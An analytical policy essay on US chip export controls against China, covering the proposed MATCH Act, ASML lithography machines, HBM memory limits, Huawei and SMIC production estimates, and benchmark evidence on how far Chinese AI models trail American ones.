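The first control was a diplomatic deal. According to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by Amuse on X, Washington could not block the sale of an EUV machine to China because the machine contained too little American technology. American officials instead showed the Dutch government an intelligence assessment, and the Dutch let the export licence lapse. This happened in 2019, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

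In October 2022 BIS restricted American equipment for Chinese factories that made processors at 16/14 nm or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nm or below, or flash memory with at least 128 layers. It also required Americans anywhere in the world to get a licence before helping such factories. American companies withdrew their engineers within days.

The rule put American toolmakers at a disadvantage until their foreign competitors faced similar controls. In July 2023 Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment, and in September the Netherlands did the same for ASML's newer immersion machines, the NXT:2000i and later models. BIS then claimed authority over exports of two older models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, to advanced Chinese factories. A year later the Dutch government took over the licensing of both.

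In December 2024 BIS added more types of equipment to its controls, put 140 more companies on the Entity List and applied the foreign direct product rule to chipmaking tools. It exempted the Netherlands and Japan from that rule because they had their own controls. *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says BIS has made no substantive update to the equipment controls since then.

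The December 2024 rule also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately from a processor. It covers any stack that can transfer more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre of its area. That includes even HBM2, which dates from 2016. An HBM2 stack transfers 256 gigabytes a second and has an area of about 92 square millimetres, which gives 2.8 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. Memory already packaged with a processor is exempt from the control. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* points out that the H200, which BIS may now license for China, contains a newer type, HBM3e, that Nvidia could not send there on its own.

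Samsung and SK Hynix needed special treatment because they make much of their memory in China, Samsung in Xi'an and SK Hynix mainly in Wuxi. BIS gave them a one-year authorisation in 2022 and an open-ended one in 2023, which let them import American equipment without separate licences. It withdrew the open-ended authorisation from the end of 2025 and replaced it with annual licences for 2026, so the companies can keep their Chinese plants running but have to reapply each year.

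### What the controls left open

Chinese factories bought as many of the older machines as they could. China accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. The article cites an estimate that China's stock of DUV machines has more than doubled since the end of 2023, to at least 340. A congressional committee that looked only at immersion machines found that 26 per cent of ASML's went to China in 2022 and 70 per cent in 2024, according to AFP's *US report says European giant, others sell to Chinese military-linked companies* (2025).

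More than half of China's machines therefore arrived after the Dutch had begun to restrict the best ones. Some went to factories that make only simple chips, but all five leading toolmakers sold to Chinese companies that the United States had restricted for their military ties.

The second gap is maintenance. ChinaTalk explains that American toolmakers are not allowed to service machines in China's advanced factories, but ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron still can, even if the machines are models they can no longer sell there. Both companies keep engineers at customers' factories to calibrate machines and replace parts.

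### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act is an attempt to close both gaps. Members of both parties introduced it in April 2026, and on 3 December congressional leaders agreed to attach it to the defence bill along with AI Overwatch. The two fullest published texts are the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) and the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). Both work in roughly the same way:

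1. American officials list the machines and parts that China can't yet make well in large numbers, and the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
2. They ask the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to stop selling the listed machines anywhere in China, and to stop supplying the listed factories altogether.
3. If a country hasn't adopted equivalent controls by the deadline, the Commerce Department has to impose American ones on its companies.

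The bill extends controls to foreign companies by lowering the threshold for American content to zero. It also covers foreign machines containing any chip that was presumably designed or made with American technology, which includes almost every modern machine. Plants that foreign companies already own in China are exempt from the countrywide ban, so Samsung and SK Hynix could keep equipping theirs.

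The House and Senate versions differ in ways that matter to the allies, although ChinaTalk calls them identical in substance. The House text allows 240 days for negotiations, with one possible extension of 60 days, and would expire after five years. The Senate bill allows 150 days, with an extension of 90. It also directs officials to refuse licences for servicing, whereas the House text requires a licence but is less clear about how officials should decide.

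Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the machines covered by the bill as the NXT:2000i class and a comparable Nikon model, which SMIC uses in its 7 nm lines. Restricting only those machines would add little to the Dutch rules of 2023. But according to Amuse on X, the Senate's version for the defence bill covers every immersion machine, so the older models would become unavailable to all Chinese factories.

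Negotiators have since softened the part about maintenance. Eastland reports that the bill will require toolmakers to get American permission to service restricted machines, instead of banning them from doing so outright. How much this helps ASML depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, the permit requirement would be close to a ban, while case-by-case review would let officials keep some machines running and use the threat of refusal as leverage.

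Mast argues in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China can't make its own chips without these machines. He is right about new advanced factories, but existing ones are harder to stop. ChinaTalk cites experts who think China's advanced machines would all stop working within a year of losing service, but it doubts this. Most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly, and a Beijing company, RSLaser, might replace some of the lasers.

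Spare parts look like the bigger problem for China. ASML's lasers come mainly from Cymer in California and Gigaphoton in Japan. The United States can block Cymer's shipments under ordinary export law, but to stop Gigaphoton it would need Japan's cooperation or have to be willing to punish a Japanese company. Another risk is that Chinese engineers would learn more from machines that ASML had abandoned. A pseudonymous lithography veteran quoted in Hindustan Times expects a Chinese company, Shanghai Aishengna, to take the machines apart and study them.

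The allies object more to the bill's method than to its aim. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML "unacceptable" between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The European Commission has also asked Congress to drop it, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, plans to raise it with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. According to *ASML Aktie* (2026), a Dutch minister complained that the United States was still letting very advanced AI chips go to China while demanding more restrictions from its allies.

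This last complaint is hard to answer, because the arrangement lets an American company sell to China what BIS will license while a Dutch one loses its market. There is still a case for stricter rules on machines, since an H200 adds a fixed amount of computing power while a lithography machine adds the ability to make more. Supporters of the bill can also reply that American toolmakers have given up Chinese service revenue since 2022, and that the Netherlands and Japan have had four years to match them. The Trump administration has not endorsed the bill, though The Korea Times cites a report that officials gave technical advice on it.

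### What SMIC can make

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's newest chips on a process it calls N+3. Engineers who took apart a Huawei phone processor made this way found that SMIC had packed transistors more densely than before, but that N+3 was still a 7 nm-class process and the chip was much less efficient than foreign ones (Lee, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*). Chinese expansion plans also mention 5 nm. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have.

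SMIC doesn't publish its yields, and outside estimates are rough. In May 2025 the Japanese bank Mizuho put the yield of Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 30 per cent, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025). The Russian trade site MForum repeated a rumour of 30 per cent for SMIC's 7 nm process in February 2026. By December, industry insiders had told Hindustan Times that advanced chips made on old machines had a yield of about 40 per cent, compared with the usual 80. SMIC may have improved, or the figures may describe dies of different sizes. The 80 per cent can't apply to the largest AI chips, since even a good foundry would lose about half of those if it didn't save some by switching off their faulty units.

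Estimates of capacity differ even more. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. MForum relays a Nikkei Asia report that all of China could process only 20,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nm in early 2026, with plans for 100,000 within two years and 500,000 by 2030.

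Even the lower estimate is enough for a lot of AI chips. If each wafer holds 65 large dies and 40 per cent of them work, it yields 26 good dies. A million good dies a year would then take about 3,200 wafers a month, or 16 per cent of Nikkei's figure and 5 per cent of SemiAnalysis's for 2026. The remaining capacity must also supply phone processors and AI chips from other Chinese designers, but a shortage of processor dies alone would not explain why Huawei is so far behind Nvidia.

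### Huawei's output compared with Nvidia's

Huawei doesn't publish production figures either. The table converts the main estimates into H100 equivalents. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* rates the Ascend 910B at a third of an H100. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that researchers at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, found the 910C to be 60 per cent as good as an H100, so each of its two dies is worth about 0.3 of an H100. Epoch AI puts the newer Ascend 950 at roughly half an H100.

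| Year | Source of the estimate | Ascend output | Approximate H100 equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | SemiAnalysis | 507,000 chips | 170,000 |
| 2025 | Mizuho forecast | 700,000 chips | 230,000 to 420,000 |
| 2025 | SemiAnalysis forecast | 805,000 chips | 270,000 to 480,000 |
| 2025 | Huawei's plan, from unnamed sources | Up to 1 million dies | Up to 300,000 |
| 2026 | Huawei's plan of September 2025, from unnamed sources | 1.6 million dies | 480,000 |
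| 2026 | Huawei's reported target for the 950PR | 750,000 chips | 375,000 |

The SemiAnalysis chip counts come from The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, and the plans for dies come from Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*. The 950PR target is in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. The ranges for 2025 depend on the mix of 910B and 910C chips.

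The ratios are not strictly comparable, because DeepSeek's is a judgement of how the chip performs in use. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*. Huawei says the 950PR performs 1,000 trillion such operations a second, which gives a ratio of 1,000 ÷ 1,979, or about 0.5. This method ignores memory and the links between chips.

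If Huawei makes 750,000 of these chips in 2026 and they amount to less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's output, Nvidia must be producing the equivalent of more than 9 million H100s. Even if Huawei made twice as many chips as estimated, its output would be only about 8 per cent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects the gap in performance per chip to grow to about 17.5 times on paper in 2027, and Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

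The early figures also exaggerate what Chinese factories could make, because Huawei was using dies from TSMC. SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei had stockpiled 2.9 million of these dies, and predicted in September 2025 that they would run out within nine months. So 2026 is probably the first year in which most Ascend chips contain Chinese-made dies.

### The shortage of memory

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI agree that HBM is now the main limit on Huawei's output. According to a summary of SemiAnalysis's *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), about 13 million stacks had entered China, 11.4 million of them directly from Samsung. The total was enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. Once this stock is gone, Huawei will have to rely on smuggled memory or on Chinese suppliers.

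The most important Chinese supplier of HBM is ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the country's largest maker of DRAM. Making HBM requires putting thousands of tiny vertical connections through each memory die and stacking eight or more dies without breaking any. In 2025 SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT could make about 2 million stacks in 2026. At eight stacks per chip, that would supply 250,000 910Cs, or about 150,000 H100 equivalents. CXMT doesn't publish its HBM production, so outsiders can't yet tell how close it has come to that forecast.

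Huawei has tried to get round the shortage by designing its own cheaper memory. The 950PR chip reads from it at 1.6 terabytes a second, according to Huawei's announcement. That is half the speed TechNode gives for the older 910C, and a serious sacrifice in a chip meant for answering users' questions.

Memory supply should improve as CXMT expands in 2027 and 2028, but Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese production to catch up with Nvidia's needs by 2030. The MATCH Act would make the expansion harder because it targets CXMT's factories, among others.

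### Chinese lithography machines

China has begun to make its own DUV machines in small numbers. CNews relays a report by The Information that manufacturers planned to build five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, with SMIC, CXMT and the foundry Hua Hong as the first buyers. Shanghai Aishengna leads the work, with help from engineers at an older company, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment. If they work as well as ASML's, the 25 machines would add about 7 per cent to the 340 that China already has. Tom's Hardware reported in the spring that nobody had confirmed that the older company's own scanner was used in production.

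A Chinese EUV machine that can make chips is much further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that filled most of a factory floor. It generated EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Even that may be optimistic, since ASML took more than ten years to get from its first prototype to mass production. But the Chinese team knows that the design can work, and it can hire people who have built such a machine.

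### Did the controls speed up self-sufficiency?

Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, although critics of the controls argue that they pushed China into building one when it would otherwise have been content to buy from abroad. China started a national programme for chipmaking equipment in the 2000s and set up a state investment fund for chips in 2014. In 2015, its "Made in China 2025" plan set a target of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in core components and materials by 2025. SMIC had also reached 7 nm before the October 2022 rules, as TechInsights found one of its 7 nm chips in a cryptocurrency-mining machine that July.

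The controls led Chinese chipmakers to buy more of their equipment from Chinese toolmakers. A foundry that can buy the best foreign machine has little reason to risk its yield on a new Chinese one, but toolmakers have trouble finding faults in their machines unless a working factory uses them. The controls gave Chinese toolmakers customers with no alternative. Bernstein estimates, according to Hindustan Times, that local suppliers' share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Reuters reported that by the end of 2025 officials were also telling chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese companies.

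Subsidies explain part of that rise, and the American restrictions on Huawei and SMIC began before 2021, so we can't isolate the effect of the later rules from these figures. Still, I think the critics are probably right about tools. China has progressed fastest in etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk judges Chinese machines to be at or near the level needed for advanced chips. Controls on those machines now slow China the least, while doing the most to create competitors for American and Japanese companies.

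In Chinese state media, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes industry observers who call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever Washington does. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with 91 per cent of it from China. But its co-chief executive attributed the better-than-expected result to power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers. Most of those are simple products made on old nodes, so their sales are weak evidence of progress in AI chips.

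So far, the controls have hurt China's AI chip production more than they have helped it. SMIC had ordered an EUV machine before the Dutch stopped the sale. If it had many EUV machines and unrestricted HBM, it would presumably be making many more AI chips, and better ones, even if Chinese toolmakers were weaker. That could change around 2030 if the Shenzhen prototype leads to a usable machine years earlier than China would have built one without the controls.

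Until then, the bans on EUV machines and HBM are the main constraints on China. The limits on immersion machines restrict it much less, because it bought so many before the rules tightened. A new ban on them would mainly slow later growth and hurt makers of ordinary chips. Refusing to supply spare parts could reduce China's current output, but only if Japan and the Netherlands enforce the refusal too.

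## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The export controls have probably put Chinese AI models a few months further behind American ones than they would otherwise be, but nobody can measure the effect directly. The evidence that China is short of computing power is stronger. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 per cent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Yet the Chinese models that outside testers examined in 2026 mostly performed like American models only four to eight months older.

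### Why the effect is hard to isolate

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Comparing China with the United States doesn't isolate the effect, because their AI companies differ in other ways, including how much money they have. China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 per cent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. With so little revenue, they would buy fewer chips even without the controls, but having fewer chips also limits what they can sell.

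The controls also act slowly. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model behind its success in early 2025, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which China could import legally until October 2023. V3 therefore shows how weak the 2022 limits were, but it is little help in judging the later ones. A developer that stocked up in 2023 can use those chips until about 2028, and smuggling delays the effect further.

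Beijing has contributed to the shortage by discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's H20 and later its H200. As a result, China has fewer Nvidia chips than it would have under the American rules alone.

Finally, a model's score doesn't reveal how much compute went into it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number, and Epoch AI publishes it alongside estimates of training compute:

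| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (operations) | Index score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |

Models with similar scores can differ greatly in the compute they used. Kimi K2.5, from Beijing-based Moonshot, scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about 1/86 of the estimated compute. Epoch AI calls its Grok 4 estimate speculative, but even a large error would leave a wide gap.

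### China's share of the world's computing power

The 72 and 10 per cent shares come from customs records and domestic production figures. An earlier count by Epoch AI used known clusters of AI chips, and found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of their total performance and China 15 per cent. The two counts measure different things, so the drop from 15 to 10 per cent doesn't show that China's share fell. The Federal Reserve (2026), which also used the cluster data, warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because they covered only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing.

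Both methods count chips by location, so when a Chinese company trains a model in Malaysia, they count the compute as Malaysian. China's real access is therefore greater than 10 per cent, but hard to quantify. ChinaTalk argues that even the American government can't know how China uses compute without something like a rule requiring providers to identify their customers.

National totals also don't show how much compute the leading developers have. Most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier developers, according to Epoch AI. Much of America's is used to recommend videos, serve advertisements or run other companies' software. If China gave its best developers a larger share of its compute than America does, they would be less far behind than the country as a whole.

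China is further behind in single large sites. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. A developer can split a training run between sites, but this is slower and more complicated.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Testers usually express the gap in months. They take a new Chinese model, find the American model with the same score and compare the release dates. Many use open-weight models, which anyone can download, as a stand-in for Chinese models, because the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese and the leading American models are closed.

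Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones on its general index by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its analysis of earlier models found a gap of three months, or 7 points. The one-month difference is too small to show a trend, since the uncertainty in a single model's score is equivalent to several months of progress.

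The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, got twice that figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April. CAISI (2026) gave the model nine sets of problems in five fields: cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It estimated the difficulty of each problem and the ability of each model together, as an examiner might for students who sat different papers. DeepSeek V4's estimated ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

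DeepSeek V4 scored 800 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, then the best American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. Every 200 points triples the odds of solving a problem, so the 460-point gap multiplies the odds by 3^2.3, or about 12. GPT-5.5 should therefore solve about 93 per cent of the problems that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models only two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test problems. DeepSeek V4 scored 97 per cent on a public mathematics competition and GPT-5.5 scored 100, but they scored 44 and 78 per cent on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language. DeepSeek may have trained V4 with the public tests in mind, or V4 may be weaker at long programming tasks. Either way, a buyer who relied on the public scores would overrate the model.

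CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, so its neutrality matters. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests CAISI probably has a political agenda, and notes that the index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady gap, while CAISI's showed a widening one. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

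Britain's AI Security Institute tested only hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and longer simulated attacks on company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), matched American models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before. In a 32-step attack, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a model almost seven months older. The institute had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025.

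| Test | Date | Models behind | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | Leading open models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, five fields | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks and simulated attacks | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

A lag measured this way may not hold for later models. When UK AISI tested GLM-5.2, the American models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had just made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had seen, and it warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would make similar jumps. A few weeks later, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, which beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 had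 topped Arena's coding leaderboard within hours of its launch, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage, which is harder to interpret. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), citing Bloomberg Intelligence, says the gap fell from 9 per cent in May to 6 per cent in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent in October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, by late November the best American model scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model scored 47. That is a gap of 28 per cent. China can't have fallen that far behind in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, and percentages depend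 heavily on which tests are included. For example, DeepSeek V4 is 3 per cent behind GPT-5.5 on the mathematics competition above and 44 per cent behind on PortBench.

### How a sevenfold gap in compute becomes a gap of months

The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China. This is consistent with a lag of only a few months, because AI advances so fast that even a large advantage in compute puts a country only a short time ahead.

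Suppose the compute behind the leading models grows fourfold a year, and better algorithms triple what developers can do with the same compute. "Effective" compute then grows twelvefold a year. A follower with the same algorithms but only one *R*-th of the leader's compute is where the leader was *t* years ago, where 12 to the power *t* equals *R*. Therefore

t = ln(R) ÷ ln(12)

| Leader's compute relative to follower's | Lag |
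| --- | --- |
| 2 times | 3 months |
| 4 times | 7 months |
| 7 times | 9 months |
| 14 times | 13 months |

Each doubling of the ratio adds only about three months, so a policy could halve China's computing power and hardly show up in comparisons of models.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much the controls have slowed China. Nvidia told investors in November 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations had consistently brought in 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre revenue. If China had received that share of the world's compute since 2022, and everyone else proportionally less, the American advantage in compute would be about two or three to one. China's lag would be four to six months instead of more than nine, so the controls would have added roughly four or five months. This estimate uses national totals in place of the leading developers' compute, ignores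 rented chips, and assumes that compute is the only difference between the two countries. It is therefore better evidence of how large an effect to expect than of how large the effect has been.

Chinese developers have done better than the formula predicts. GPT-5 used about 11 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5 by Epoch AI's estimates, yet Kimi came within 2 points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. If algorithms triple in efficiency each year, they would have become about 1.7 times as efficient in that time, which leaves most of the elevenfold difference unexplained. Moonshot, Kimi's developer, may have unusually good engineers or may have learned from American models. The estimate for GPT-5 may also be wrong.

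In *distillation*, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This gives it good training examples without using the compute or paying the experts needed to create them. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation campaigns, which it attributed to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Anthropic competes with these companies, and outsiders can't check its attribution. Moonshot says Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

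Distillation needs a stronger model to copy from, so it can shorten a follower's lag considerably but is a poor way to take the lead. It also weakens the controls, because the follower benefits from computation done on American chips without importing them.

### Training one model and serving millions of users

The controls were never likely to stop a competent developer from training one good model the size of Kimi K2.5, because a single training run needs few chips. About 2,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed could perform the estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations behind that model in 85 days. At the same speed, 757 H100s, just under the new threshold for foreign data centres, would take about seven and a half months. China has imported, smuggled and made the equivalent of well over a million H100s.

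Serving the model is different, because the work grows with every user. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each *token*, a word or part of a word. Take a model with 32 billion active parameters and 100 million users who each get through 20,000 tokens a day. The daily total is

2 × 32 × 10⁹ × 20,000 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.3 × 10²³ operations

That would occupy about 7,500 H100s around the clock at 20 per cent of their peak, a more typical rate for serving. If a tenth of the users switched to coding agents that each process a million tokens a day, the company would need about 44,000 H100s. Developers also need chips for experiments, most of which fail, and a shortage forces them to choose between research and serving customers.

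Chinese developers can partly avoid this choice by publishing their models. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 on H200 and B200 chips rented from a cloud company, and any American business can do the same. DeepSeek then gains foreign users without needing chips to serve them, though it gives up most of the revenue.

UK AISI compared the cost of using DeepSeek V4 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on tasks that both models always solved. At the developers' advertised prices, DeepSeek's model cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's cost $12.50. Low prices don't show that Chinese companies have compute to spare, because a company may be able to supply only a limited amount at that price. DeepSeek may have built a model that needs little compute because it had little, or it may be selling at a loss to attract users.

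### What Chinese developers say about shortages

DeepSeek has been unusually frank about its lack of chips. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In February 2025 DeepSeek stopped selling new credit to business users for nearly three weeks because it lacked server capacity. In its technical report on V3.2 that December, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to using less training compute than the leading closed models.

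Tencent's statements about its chip supply changed as its stockpile ran down. In May 2025 its president, Martin Lau, said the company had enough high-end chips to train several more generations of models. In November the company said the limited supply of AI chips would keep its spending on equipment that year below plan. At about the same time Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company could not install servers fast enough to meet demand, though he was describing a shortage that affected suppliers worldwide.

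eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that Chinese executives were also cautious about overtaking the United States. That month Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that OpenAI could devote a lot of compute to next-generation research, while his own team spent most of its resources on meeting existing commitments. He estimated at most a 20 per cent chance that a Chinese company would pass the leading American ones within three to five years.

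These statements are limited evidence, because a company short of chips can blame the shortage for a weak model and use it to argue for government help. American developers also ration their services, even though export controls don't restrict their access to chips. Anthropic, for example, introduced weekly limits for heavy users in 2025. Tencent's remark is the most convincing because it came with a cut in spending that investors could check.

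In August 2025 a Huawei executive claimed that Chinese chipmakers had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*, though Huawei was still using dies made by TSMC at the time. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that is technically plausible. If it is, Chinese chips are good enough for serious training, though 50,000 is a lot for a model that 2,000 H100s might be able to train.

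The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that Chinese officials had urged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips, and that the company went back to Nvidia's after repeated failures. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, and to use Chinese ones at extra cost when they have to.

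### The dispute over whether the controls work

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success did not mean the controls had failed. He said its V3 model was close to American models seven to ten months older and was made for somewhat less money, which was roughly what he would expect from falling costs. He expected the best systems of 2026 or 2027 to need millions of chips, and argued that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them. That winter Lennart Heim, then at RAND, argued that controls take years to have their full effect, and that a chip shortage limits the number of experiments and users more than the quality of a single model.

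Forecasts of supply support this view. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028, according to Epoch AI. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress says Chinese orders compete with American ones for scarce chips.

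The controls had been tightening since 2022, yet UK AISI and Bloomberg Intelligence both found that Chinese models were catching up in the period to mid-2026. This is awkward for those who say the controls have worked. They can attribute the progress to stockpiles, the H20, rented chips and distillation, all of which are real, but their argument is hard to disprove if it credits the controls for every gap and puts every Chinese success down to a leak. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls, since they hold back Anthropic's competitors.

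Nvidia's Jensen Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025, saying they had cut the company's share of the Chinese market from 95 per cent to 50 and encouraged Chinese competitors. In June, the White House adviser David Sacks said Chinese models were only three to six months behind. After Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Sacks said the United States should not slow its own developers with excessive regulation, according to NDTV.

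Liao's *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* makes a more technical version of the argument. It says that chip counts are the wrong measure, because China may not need each Huawei chip to match Nvidia's if it can link enough of them into large, well-organised systems. Huawei already does this. Linking chips helps make up for weaker individual chips, but it doesn't help much with a shortage, because each system uses more of them.

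If the controls failed, it is also hard to explain why Chinese companies went to such lengths to get American chips. Moonshot probably would not train its models in foreign data centres, nor would smugglers risk prison, if Huawei's chips were good and plentiful enough. Huang's two complaints are also hard to reconcile. If China had replaced Nvidia's chips without much loss, lifting the controls would bring Nvidia few sales. His claim that the controls cost Nvidia a market is stronger, since it can be true whether or not they slowed Chinese AI.

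### What 2027 could show

The rule of 19 November 2026 may provide better evidence, because it restricted rented chips suddenly and affects some developers more than others. Moonshot rents the computing power it trains on and prefers foreign providers. If it loses all of that access, it expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more, a person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters (carried by The Business Times). Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then not appear until about mid-2027. Moonshot has reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for capacity in Europe.

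Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November, but it is already late. One of Reuters' sources blamed part of the delay on better safeguards against distillation. The new rule can't explain much of the delay so far, but the source thought it could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size.

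In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. He says safeguards against distillation mostly affect *post-training*, the refinement of an existing model, and so slow the updates between major releases. A shortage of compute mainly affects *pretraining*, the long first stage that gives a new flagship its basic abilities. If updates arrive on time but new flagships are late, a compute shortage is the more likely cause.

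Comparing companies would also help show whether the rule slowed Chinese AI. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. Researchers could compare how each group's progress changed after November, a method economists call *difference in differences*. If the first group fell behind the second, the rule would be a good explanation, since anything that affected all Chinese developers equally would cancel out. With four companies and a few releases a year, the result would be suggestive at best, and it wouldn't show what effect the controls had before 2026.

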